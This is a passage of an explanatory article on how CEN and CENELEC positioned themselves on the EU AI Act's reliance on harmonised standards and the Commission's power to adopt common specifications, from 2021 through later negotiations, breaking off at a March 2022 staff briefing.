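# CEN and CENELEC's official positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

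## How EU standards work and what the Commission proposed in April 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives examples such as software that scores exams, AI in robot-assisted surgery and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the Act mostly does not specify how. The EU relies on European standards for those details and has asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. While the law was being negotiated, they also took public positions on what it should contain.

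CEN is the European Committee for Standardization and CENELEC the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. Both are private associations, not EU agencies. CENELEC covers electrical and electronic technology and CEN most other subjects, and they run joint committees where the two fields overlap. Their members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France, and national electrotechnical committees. CEN-CENELEC's *Annual Report 2020* counted 43 members in 34 countries, including Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. It also counted 446 technical committees and 23,464 European standards. EU Regulation 1025/2012 recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the telecommunications standards institute, as the three European standardisation organisations. The Commission can request standards with legal effect under EU product law only from these three.

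### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's model for product law since 2008. Laws of this type set "essential requirements" that a product must meet and leave manufacturers some freedom in how to meet them (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a particular law, offer one detailed way to meet these requirements.

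For example, Article 9 of the proposal required the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. A company selling exam-scoring software would have to identify the known and foreseeable risks, evaluate them, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The article gave no method for rating the harm to a student who was wrongly failed, and no threshold for acceptable risk. A standard could supply the method and perhaps some of the criteria for judging acceptability.

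The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the subjects it wants covered and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on the request. The standardisation organisation then has one month to accept or refuse. In CEN and CENELEC, the Technical Boards make that decision and also supervise the technical committees. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, as its Joint Research Centre notes. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the Commission lists ten subjects, beginning with risk management.

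Experts from companies, research institutes, public bodies and civil society then draft the text in a working group. They join through their national standards body, usually for a fee. They work by consensus, which in standardisation means no sustained opposition on important points, not necessarily unanimity. Commission officials attend the AI committee's meetings to point out problems early, but they do not draft.

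Agreements with ISO and IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards as European ones. According to Gornet and Maxwell, such standards make up almost 33% of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's. This route proved difficult for AI risk management. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 helps organisations manage risks to their own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2024 the European committee declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish.

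Once the committee's draft is stable, it goes to public enquiry. National members collect comments in their own countries, and the committee works through them. The national members then hold a formal vote, weighted by country. If the vote is positive, every member must publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), from CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, put the usual time for a European standard at three to five years.

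A standard approved by the members has no special status in EU law until the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a step known as citation. The Commission cites a standard only if it finds that the text covers the legal requirements. Outside consultants normally do much of this checking. For the AI standards, the Commission's digital department does it directly, according to webinar slides from DIN, the German standards body. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

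Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If the exam-software company follows a cited risk management standard, authorities must presume that it meets the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The company may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way. Gornet and Maxwell consider this freedom largely theoretical because the alternative is harder and more expensive, and they describe harmonised standards as "quasi obligatory" for firms that want to stay competitive. In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The private associations that write these standards therefore have considerable public power, and good reason to care who else may write them.

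### Articles 40 and 41 of the proposal

Article 40 of the April 2021 proposal applied this arrangement to AI. High-risk systems that conformed to cited harmonised standards, or to parts of them, would be presumed to meet the requirements those standards covered.

Article 41 gave the Commission a second route. It could adopt "common specifications", technical specifications of its own, on any of three grounds:

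- harmonised standards did not exist;
- the Commission considered the relevant harmonised standards insufficient;
- there was a need to address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns.

A system that followed the common specifications would enjoy the same presumption of conformity as one that followed a harmonised standard.

These grounds were broad. No harmonised standard for the Act existed or could have existed in April 2021, so the missing-standards ground would be available from when the law applied until the first standard was cited. The article did not require the Commission to request a standard first, or to wait for the organisations to miss a deadline. The Commission would judge whether a standard was "insufficient", and the article set no test for this. The safety or fundamental rights ground did not depend on the state of the standards, so on its wording the Commission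 could have adopted common specifications for risk management even if a cited standard already covered it.

The procedure for adopting common specifications gave the standards bodies little role. The Commission would adopt them by implementing act, a type of secondary legislation on which a committee of member states votes. It would have to gather the views of "relevant bodies or expert groups" set up under sectoral EU law, a description that does not fit CEN or CENELEC. Providers who departed from the specifications would have to justify that their own solution was at least equivalent, a duty Article 40 did not attach to harmonised standards. The specifications would therefore have placed a somewhat heavier legal burden on companies than the standards they replaced.

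The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 already allowed common specifications where standards were missing or insufficient, or where public health concerns called for them, and Article 41 closely resembles that clause. There was also a reasonable case for a fallback in AI, because the law would apply from a fixed date whether or not the standards were ready, and the subject matter was unusual for product standards. Gornet and Maxwell point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. They argue that standards cannot show this, because whether a system violates someone's rights depends too much on context and ultimately needs a judge to decide. Their argument applies equally to a technical specification from the Commission and to a standard written by a committee.

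Article 41 affected the basis of CEN and CENELEC's role. The Commission already wrote the request for a standard, assessed the result and could refuse to cite it, but these powers did not let it write a standard itself. Article 41 would let it do without the standardisation organisations altogether, and both sides would know this in every negotiation over a standard's content or timing. CEN and CENELEC probably also had a financial interest, because their national members sell standards, while anyone can read an implementing act in the Official Journal for free. This account of their interests is an inference from how the system works. Such interests explain why two technical organisations paid such close attention to one article of a long bill, but do not make their later arguments wrong. The final Act kept the power but attached conditions to it.

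The DIN slides, from a later stage, suggest how the fallback came to work in practice. They list several remedies for the difficulty of reaching consensus in the AI committee, including making clear the effects of common specifications, which they describe as unwelcome to all sides.

### JTC 21 and the first statements

CEN and CENELEC were preparing for AI legislation before the Commission proposed it. In December 2018 they set up a Focus Group on AI to explore what standards Europe needed. The Commission published a White Paper on AI, its first outline of a possible law, in February 2020, and the two organisations responded in June with a document that the Focus Group had prepared. A roadmap for AI standards followed that September. CEN and CENELEC later created a permanent committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), to write European AI standards, partly on the basis of the recommendations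 in the White Paper response.

Sources give different dates for that committee's founding. In their position paper on the AI Act, from October 2021, CEN and CENELEC gave the year as 2020. They announced the launch on 3 March 2021, in CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An overview page, CEN-CENELEC's *Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies*, gives "the beginning of 2021", and the organisations' current AI page, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 1 June 2021. In its rolling plan for ICT standardisation, the European Commission writes that JTC 21 "started its activities on June 1 2021", which helps to explain the different dates. CEN and CENELEC probably decided to create the committee in 2020, though this is conjecture, then announced it in March 2021 and started its work in June. Slides from 2021 by the Focus Group's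 co-chair, Bezombes (2021), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, fit this sequence, since they refer to a "future JTC".

Danish Standards, the Danish member, runs the secretariat of JTC 21, which now has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. The committee's two main tasks are to adopt suitable international standards and to write European ones where EU law or European needs call for them. Bezombes expected in 2021 that most of the international AI committee's standards would form the basis of the European ones. This did not hold for at least one central requirement, risk management, because joint development of that standard was later refused.

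When the Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, JTC 21 therefore existed but had probably not begun its work. CEN and CENELEC responded the same day with a short news item. They welcomed the questions the proposal raised, spoke of opportunities for Europe's "digital sovereignty", presented the new committee and said they were "ready to support the European Commission". They offered help more than they assessed the proposal, and published their detailed position six months later.

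The negotiations that followed lasted three years. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two reached a political agreement at the last round of talks, held on 6–8 December 2023 according to André's *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of Commission slides. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

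### Official positions and other statements

Few documents from these years state what CEN and CENELEC as organisations wanted from the law, and only the position paper of October 2021 is devoted to the Act. The responses they submitted to Commission consultations in their own name carry similar authority. This includes the 2020 response on the White Paper, even though the Focus Group drafted it. News items on their website are also official, but most are announcements and contain little argument.

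Statements by employees of the organisations' Brussels office, in briefings or at conferences, usually reflect the official line, but the members have not necessarily approved them. The same caution applies to statements from JTC 21. Its business plan of March 2022, which includes the remark that the Act's application "will heavily depend" on harmonised standards, is signed by the committee's secretary, Kim Skov Hilding, on behalf of the committee's members. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) is a conference presentation by Hilding, the chair Sebastian Hallensleben and the vice-chair Patrick Bezombes. Committee officers often knew best how the drafting was going, so they are good sources on deadlines and feasibility, but they had no mandate to set the two organisations' policy on the law.

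ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) carries a warning not to take it as the official position of the bodies it quotes, although a JTC 21 task group reviews its contents.

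## 2021: the position paper on the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC published their position paper on the AI Act in October 2021, after the Commission's public consultation on the proposal had closed on 6 August. Parliament and the Council could still change the Act's text.

CEN and CENELEC supported the main design of the proposal, including its use of the New Legislative Framework and its risk-based approach, which places the heaviest duties on the systems most likely to cause harm. Their support for the framework is unsurprising, since it gives their standards legal effect. Their requests concerned the role of standards and standards bodies within this design.

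### Sector laws, timing, international standards and the AI Board

A medical device that contains AI would fall under both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation. CEN and CENELEC asked for clarity on how the Act would fit with such sector laws. Article 8 of the final Act partly addresses this request by letting providers include the testing and documentation the Act requires in the procedures they already follow under the sector law.

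Consumer representatives worried more about gaps than duplication. ANEC (2021), which represents consumers in European standardisation, pointed out that the proposal relied on assessment procedures from existing product laws, which legislators had designed for mechanical or chemical hazards. It expected most makers of AI toys and connected appliances to assess their own products, even where the risk was high.

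CEN and CENELEC also wanted an early standardisation request, and asked the Commission to include it in the next annual work programme, which sets out its priorities for European standards. They had good reason to hurry, since a European standard usually takes three to five years. The Commission made its request in May 2023, nineteen months after the paper, which was early in relation to the legislation but late given the time standards take to develop.

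CEN and CENELEC also asked for alignment with the work of ISO and IEC. Companies that sell worldwide prefer to follow one set of standards, and a committee that can adopt an existing text avoids years of drafting. ANEC, which had joined both the Focus Group and JTC 21, however, expected European standards to address European values and fundamental rights specifically, and "not just adopt International Standards" that might not reflect them.

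Events have favoured ANEC on the Act's central requirements. There was the trouble over risk management, and the European Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was unsuitable for the quality management system that Article 17 requires, because the standard and the Act rest on different ideas of "risk" and have different overall objectives. Alignment may still work for less contested subjects, such as terminology.

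The last of these requests was for a seat on the European AI Board, a body of national authorities that would advise the Commission on applying the Act. CEN and CENELEC did not get one. Under Article 65 of the final Act, the Board consists of one representative per member state, although it may invite outside experts to particular meetings. Article 67 instead made CEN, CENELEC and ETSI permanent members of a new advisory forum, which provides the Board and the Commission with technical expertise. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity are also permanent members, and the Commission appoints the others from industry, civil society and academia for limited terms.

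The forum only advises, so this is less than CEN and CENELEC asked for. But under Article 41 of the final text, the European Commission must consult the forum when it drafts common specifications, so the two organisations are guaranteed a hearing on any specification that would compete with their own standards. The April 2021 proposal gave them no such right.

### The case against Article 41

CEN and CENELEC objected to common specifications partly on principle. They argued that law-making and standard-setting should stay separate, and that this separation would break down if the Commission wrote the technical specifications as well as proposing the law and judging the standards.

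The principle works well when the law itself settles the political questions. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives the example of EU rules on watercraft, which set the maximum noise in decibels. This leaves a standards committee little to decide except matters such as how to measure the noise. The AI Act proposal, however, required a biometric identification system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Turning that phrase into a specification means deciding how many people a system may wrongly identify, and perhaps whether the figure may differ between groups. These are political choices, and a private committee is no better placed to make them than the Commission, which answers to Parliament. The separation argument therefore counts against broad standards as much as against common specifications.

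CEN and CENELEC also warned that common specifications could displace standards and confuse the market. The proposed Article 41 was broad enough to make this a fair reading. A company could have built its testing around a standard and then faced a second official document that covered the same ground with different tests and the same legal benefit. Experts might also have been less willing to spend years on a standard that the Commission could displace. The warning is much weaker where no standard exists, because there is nothing to displace and companies have no official guidance.

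CEN and CENELEC also argued that the Commission's route might lack openness and consensus. An implementing act does not need the public enquiry or the members' vote that a European standard goes through. ANEC shared some of this concern and asked the Commission to consult stakeholders extensively on any draft, "beyond the usual comitology procedures", meaning the vote in the member states' committee. But it accepted the Commission's power to adopt common specifications, because standards bodies may refuse a request and the EU needs a fallback. On this view, the lack of openness could be fixed within Article 41. Galvagna later went further and recommended common specifications as a way to deal with safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards had missed.

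For all this, CEN and CENELEC did not ask legislators to delete Article 41. They described a risk and left it there.

### A harder line on machinery

CEN and CENELEC had been much blunter three months earlier. On the same day as the AI Act, the Commission had proposed a Machinery Regulation to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive, and the proposal included an equivalent power. In their July 2021 response, they demanded that legislators delete that power.

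CEN and CENELEC argued in the paper that having the Commission write specifications would probably be no faster than developing standards. This is a more practical objection than the one about separate roles, because speed is the main reason to have a fallback. The Commission would need to find experts, consult interested parties and win the member states' support, but it would not have to reach consensus among companies and national standards bodies, which has proved difficult in JTC 21. Which route is quicker probably depends on whether the delay comes from the technical work or from disagreement, which the Commission can resolve by making the decision itself.

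The response also dealt with high-risk AI in machinery, where the two proposals overlapped. A robot arm might rely on an AI system to detect a person nearby and stop in time, so a software failure could injure someone. CEN and CENELEC also warned of a shortage of AI specialists. This would slow down a standards committee, but it also supports their argument about speed, because the Commission would have to recruit from the same small group.

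It is not certain why CEN and CENELEC took a harder line on machinery. One likely reason is that about 780 standards already supported the machinery rules, and common specifications could have disrupted a system that already worked. For AI, they had no harmonised standards to defend, and an outright demand to delete common specifications would have raised the question of what companies should use in the meantime.

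CEN and CENELEC also asked for at least 36 months to adapt those 780 standards to the new regulation, which would mean finishing more than 21 a month on average. Peter Broertjes, the Commission's policy officer for machinery, told a webinar in May 2023 that the transitional period would be 42 months, six more than the minimum they had requested, and that there were over 800 harmonised machinery standards (slides from CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Not all of the extra six months could be used, because the Commission had yet to issue the standardisation request that the webinar was about. CEN and CENELEC were unsuccessful on common specifications, as the final Machinery Regulation kept a power to adopt them.

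### How open is standard-setting?

CEN and CENELEC complained that the Commission's route might lack openness. Their own process is open at the public enquiry stage, but the drafting is closed to outsiders. Under their internal rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work. Their code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes from revealing, without consent, who else was there or whom those people work for.

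During the negotiations, civil society groups criticised this system over access and competence. EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, which the digital rights network wrote with ANEC and the European Disability Forum, described the standards organisations as dominated by industry and inaccessible to anyone without the resources to learn the procedures and pay to take part. The three groups also considered fundamental rights "clearly beyond the expertise and remit" of these organisations. They gave the example of the proposal's clause on examining training data for bias, where a standard could end up deciding which differences in treatment count as discrimination. They wanted the Act to limit standards to technical performance, documentation and procedure.

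Galvagna reached similar conclusions from interviews with people who worked on the AI standards and with civil society organisations. She wrote that most of the experts in JTC 21 were company employees, and that most of her interviewees saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. She called her findings inconclusive. Her sample was small, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public, which is some evidence that the process lacks openness.

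The two criticisms need different remedies. More seats and money for civil society would improve access but would not give a standards committee the authority to interpret fundamental rights. Galvagna doubted that wider participation could supply the missing legal and political guidance. CEN and CENELEC have done more to improve access than to address the lack of authority and guidance.

Their main response was a task group on inclusiveness within JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter* presented the group as a way to meet the May 2023 standardisation request, which required CEN and CENELEC to help all relevant stakeholders take part. The Commission, however, dates the group to January 2023, four months before the request, and credits the idea to ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. If the Commission is right,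 the initiative came from the under-represented groups themselves. A trade union representative has chaired the task group from the start.

The task group's newsletter first appeared on 16 January 2024. By early 2026 it had reached ten editions and about 500 subscribers, and anyone can read it online. It helps outsiders learn what JTC 21 is working on and when to comment, but it does not give them access to the working documents. CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that their efforts to inform the public about the AI standards had gone "beyond what was customary for other standards". That may well be true, but it also suggests that the public is customarily told little about standards work.

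There is better evidence that civil society has gained some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. Other active participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. EU money makes some of this possible. The Commission pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standardisation work, of which AI is only a part.

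The task group also surveyed JTC 21's experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that more than half are from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are "independents". This seems to contradict Galvagna's description of two years earlier. The membership may have changed, but the difference may also depend on how experts were categorised, since an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official figures, and the membership list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount would also not show who attends most meetings or writes most of the text.

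The clearest step on competence came in 2026, when the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC to contribute its research and expertise on rights to the work of JTC 21. This answers part of the criticism, but it is also a partial concession, as the committee had by then been working on AI for about five years. Although FRA can tell engineers what discrimination law requires, its involvement does not remove the objection that a private body should not be deciding such questions.

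### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

The dispute over openness reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, had asked the European Commission whether a process without public minutes or a list of participants allowed enough democratic control. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. The group then requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and in August the Commission answered the request, saying that it did not hold the documents.

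The complaint was based on the legal status of standards. Corporate Europe Observatory cited *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The group argued that the same principles should apply to how standards are developed. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents, much as it does for its own expert groups.

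Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how people should design and use high-risk AI. She also found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the organisations produce them.

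The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling did not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It argued that releasing those documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems and, with them, much of the technical knowledge.

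This last point is persuasive against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, since a committee can include a company's engineer and still publish the company's name. The argument about drafts is stronger as law than as policy, because the important choices have already been made by the time the Official Journal cites a standard. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might also cover minutes and lists of participants.

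Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. In her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the standards before approval, and work to involve more of civil society. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more transparent. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct; as private associations, CEN and CENELEC were not under investigation, and they decide whether to change their confidentiality rules.

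## 2022 to 2024: from opposing common specifications to limiting them

CEN and CENELEC addressed common specifications again in June 2022, when they responded to the Commission's March proposal on sustainable products. The proposal covered matters such as durability and repair, and it included a similar power to adopt common specifications. The two organisations still called such powers contrary to the New Legislative Framework, but they also asked for clearer conditions if legislators kept them. In 2021, they had demanded the deletion of the power in the machinery proposal and only warned about the one in the AI Act.

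The response rightly named the AI Act among the proposals with a less concrete clause. The sustainable products proposal at least tied the power to events such as a refused request or "undue delays", whereas the AI Act proposal let the Commission adopt common specifications whenever it considered the existing standards insufficient. CEN and CENELEC had probably concluded that getting the clause deleted was unrealistic, since the Commission was putting the power into one product law after another.

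### The objections of June 2022

CEN and CENELEC objected to "undue delays" as a ground for common specifications. The phrase sets no deadline, so the Commission would decide when a delay was undue, even if its own assessment of the draft had caused part of the delay. The Commission was not persuaded at first, and used the same phrase in its September 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products.

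CEN and CENELEC also objected to the use of common specifications as a threat. Experts might accept wording they considered technically wrong to stop the Commission from taking over the subject, though some pressure is reasonable because a deadline with no consequence is easy to miss. Legislators could limit this pressure by narrowing the Commission's power to adopt common specifications, but could not remove it while that power existed.

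The third objection was that the AI Act proposal did not require the Commission to withdraw its common specifications once it had cited a standard on the same subject. A company that followed the cited standard might still have had to justify departing from the common specifications. The final Act fixes this problem, which was the easiest of the three to solve.

### The Council and Parliament versions

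CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a paper or open letter on Article 41 in 2022 or 2023, while legislators were rewriting it. They may have argued their case privately or through national members in contact with their own governments.

Industry groups were more vocal on common specifications in general. BusinessEurope, a confederation of national business federations, wanted them to be a time-limited fallback under "strict, finite, and clear criteria". Its *Common specifications* (July 2022) warned that the Commission's new standardisation strategy could create a parallel system. This is close to CEN and CENELEC's June response, but BusinessEurope spoke for companies, and its more detailed demands are not evidence of what the standards bodies wanted.

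The Council's December 2022 version made common specifications under Article 41 a fallback. The Commission would first have to request a standard. It could then adopt them only if the standardisation organisations refused the request, missed its deadline or delivered something that did not comply with it, and only if no cited standard covered the matter. The Council also required common specifications to be repealed after a standard was cited.

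Parliament's version of June 2023 also required a prior request but left the Commission more room. It kept "undue delays" as a condition instead of a missed deadline, and it allowed common specifications where a cited standard existed but needed revision. If the Commission saw specific fundamental rights concerns, its specifications would have had to address them. Parliament also wanted the Commission to write common specifications for reporting the energy use of high-risk systems, which would have made them the first choice on that subject. Its procedure was more favourable to CEN and CENELEC, because the Commission would have had to consult the standardisation organisations throughout the drafting.

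The final text uses the Council's deadline test and makes fundamental rights a separate ground for common specifications. Energy reporting went back to the standards bodies as a subject for the Commission's standardisation request. Most of the remaining wording matches Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted on 14 June 2023, the same day Parliament voted on its AI Act position.

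### The final Article 41

Under the final text, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act website, the Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard. At least one of four things must then have happened:

- none of the standardisation organisations accepted the request;
- they did not deliver the standards by the deadline;
- the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
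- the standards do not comply with the request.

The deadline ground gives CEN and CENELEC the clarity they wanted, but they can no longer defend a late standard by arguing that the delay was not "undue". They also cannot avoid an unrealistic deadline by refusing the request, since a refusal by every organisation is also a ground for common specifications. Their best protection is to get a realistic date into the request before the member states vote on it.

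In every case, the Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period". The Commission's short summary of the article lists unavailable standards as just one of several alternative grounds, which makes the power look wider than it is. Even so, "reasonable period" is about as vague as "undue delays", and because the Commission decides whether to cite a standard, it has considerable influence over whether a citation is to be expected.

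Before drafting, the Commission must tell the member states' committee on standards that it considers the conditions met. When the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of its specifications. A member state that thinks a common specification does not fully meet the Act's requirements can ask the Commission to amend the specification. The article also covers the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, which the April 2021 proposal did not regulate.

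| | CEN and CENELEC in 2021 | CEN and CENELEC in June 2022 | Machinery Regulation, Article 20 | AI Act, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power itself | Delete it (machinery); warning only (AI Act) | Contrary to the New Legislative Framework; clearer conditions if kept | Kept, with conditions | Kept, with conditions |
| Late standards | No condition proposed | Objection to "undue delays" | Missed deadline | Missed deadline |
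| After citation of a standard | No condition proposed | Objection to the missing duty to withdraw | Commission must repeal | Commission must repeal |
| Fundamental rights as a separate ground | Not requested | Not requested | No | Yes |
| Duty to justify an equivalent solution | Not requested | Not requested | No | Yes |

### Fundamental rights and the duty to justify

The Machinery Regulation has no fundamental rights ground because its essential requirements concern health and safety. The AI Act has one, and it is the ground that CEN and CENELEC can do least about. If JTC 21 delivered a standard on bias testing on time and as requested, but the standard contained nothing useful about disabled people, the Commission could find that it insufficiently addressed their rights, refuse to cite it and write its own specification. The article still sets no test for "insufficiently".

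The ground is nevertheless much narrower than in the 2021 proposal, because the Commission can no longer use it while a cited standard covers the requirements. The Commission can therefore use it to fill gaps left by standards, as Galvagna recommended, only if it notices the gap before citing the standard. The ground also partly duplicates the one on compliance, because a standardisation request can itself require a standard to protect fundamental rights. It is separately useful when the request was too narrow or the problem became clear only during drafting.

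The AI Act keeps the proposal's requirement that companies that don't follow a common specification justify their own solution as equivalent. If the Commission specified a method for measuring errors in exam-scoring software, a company with a different method would have to explain why its method was as good. A machinery manufacturer that ignores a common specification must still prove that its machine is safe, but Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation does not require it to show equivalence. Common specifications are therefore less voluntary under the AI Act, because other solutions must be justified against the level they set.

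This matters most for a company that has already built its tests around a draft European standard. Until the Commission cites that standard, a company following it must still justify any departure from a common specification. CEN and CENELEC's earlier warning about two competing documents therefore still applies before citation.

### The 2025 proposal to extend the power

On 21 May 2025 the Commission proposed Omnibus IV, a package of amendments that would, among other things, let it adopt common specifications under many more product laws. The EU told the WTO that it wanted an alternative to harmonised standards, with the same definition, legal effect and conditions in each law.

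CEN and CENELEC responded in a September 2025 position paper that accepted common specifications as a last resort, on the model of the Machinery Regulation, and opposed a wider power. They had once wanted the machinery power deleted, but now they wanted to defend it, with its added conditions, as the limit.

Others shared their concerns. The Council of the EU (2025) compiled comments from 14 member states that June, including a demand that the new articles follow the toys and machinery laws. German industry wanted a fallback for "well-justified cases" only, according to BDI's *Omnibus IV Simplification Package Common Specifications* (2025). In *Digitalisation and Alignment of Common Specifications* (2025), the machine-tool makers' association CECIMO raised "significant concerns" about growing use of the power. KAN (2025), which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation,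 wanted legally binding criteria and early involvement of societal groups.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 June 2026. The agreed text, in Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), largely follows the machinery model. Under that model, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a standard, the request has led to a missed deadline or similar failure, and no citation of a standard is expected. It must also repeal or amend the specifications later. The agreed text adds one ground, for standards that "do not satisfy the requirements they aim to cover". For machinery, the only change to Article 20 lets Parliament, as well as member states, challenge a common specification.

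CEN and CENELEC did not get everything they wanted. An exception allows the Commission to write common specifications under the newly covered laws without first requesting a standard, if a lack of cooperation by international standards bodies stops CEN and CENELEC from adopting international standards as harmonised ones. The Commission must show that other measures have failed, and it cannot proceed if the member states' committee delivers no opinion. It must then request a standard within six months of adopting the specifications. The exception expires after 48 months. The recitals also call for timely publication of information about any contractors who help draft the specifications, which is more openness than JTC 21 offers about its own experts.

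Parliament voted on the package in its second plenary session of November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The package does not amend the AI Act, so neither the exception nor the extra ground applies to Article 41.

### Would the Commission be any faster?

CEN and CENELEC had argued in 2021 that common specifications would probably take as long as standards. The Commission's case for a fallback rests partly on delays and partly on legal dependence on European standardisation organisations, according to *Omnibus IV* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of Commission slides for a meeting of national officials that the Council circulated in June 2025. The slides also report that 28% of CEN's harmonised standards and 67% of CENELEC's rely on ISO or IEC texts. Draft harmonised standards based on those texts had been unavailable for 15 months, since about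 the time of the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment on free access to standards.

The argument about speed does not resolve this, because Europe may need another route, even a slow one, if a dispute with an international body blocks a text. However, the Commission would presumably have to write its own text, because it could not simply copy one that ISO or IEC owns. The dependence argument is also weaker for AI risk management, where JTC 21 chose to write a European standard and the difficulty has been agreeing on its content.

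Some delay also comes from the Commission's side. The *Joint statement Common Specifications*, on the website of the Spanish standards body UNE, cites an average approval rate of only 19% for harmonised standards assessed under the consultants' system, as of August 2022. This could mean that many drafts are poor, which would give the Commission a reason to want an alternative. It could also mean that the assessment is too strict, in which case the Commission could speed up the existing route without writing any specifications.

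Common specifications can be useful to companies even if they arrive only a little sooner than harmonised standards. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers can avoid the assessment only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until one or the other is available, they need an outside assessor.

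So far, there is no example in AI of the Commission moving faster. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". This indicates that the Commission had not used Article 41 by then. The regulation amends the articles on either side of Article 41 but leaves it unchanged. It also moves machinery from the main AI Act regime to the Machinery Regulation, where manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards or common specifications until there are AI standards or specifications for machinery.

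The absence of common specifications is consistent with CEN and CENELEC's prediction but does not prove it. The Commission may have held back to avoid undermining JTC 21, or because it expected to cite standards within a reasonable period. The postponement makes Article 41 harder to use because JTC 21 now has more time to finish standards before companies need them.

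## 2022 to 2024: deadlines and what standards could deliver

The Commission would need common specifications mainly if JTC 21 failed to deliver. CEN and CENELEC had asked in 2021 for an early standardisation request. On 21 March 2022, before any request existed, their staff briefed the committee on what accepting one would involve.

### The staff briefing of March 2022

The staff described a two-phase plan. JTC 21 would start work under an early request, but the Commission could not cite the first standards until the Act was adopted. The plan gained time, but it asked experts to work from a text that Parliament and the Council could still change.

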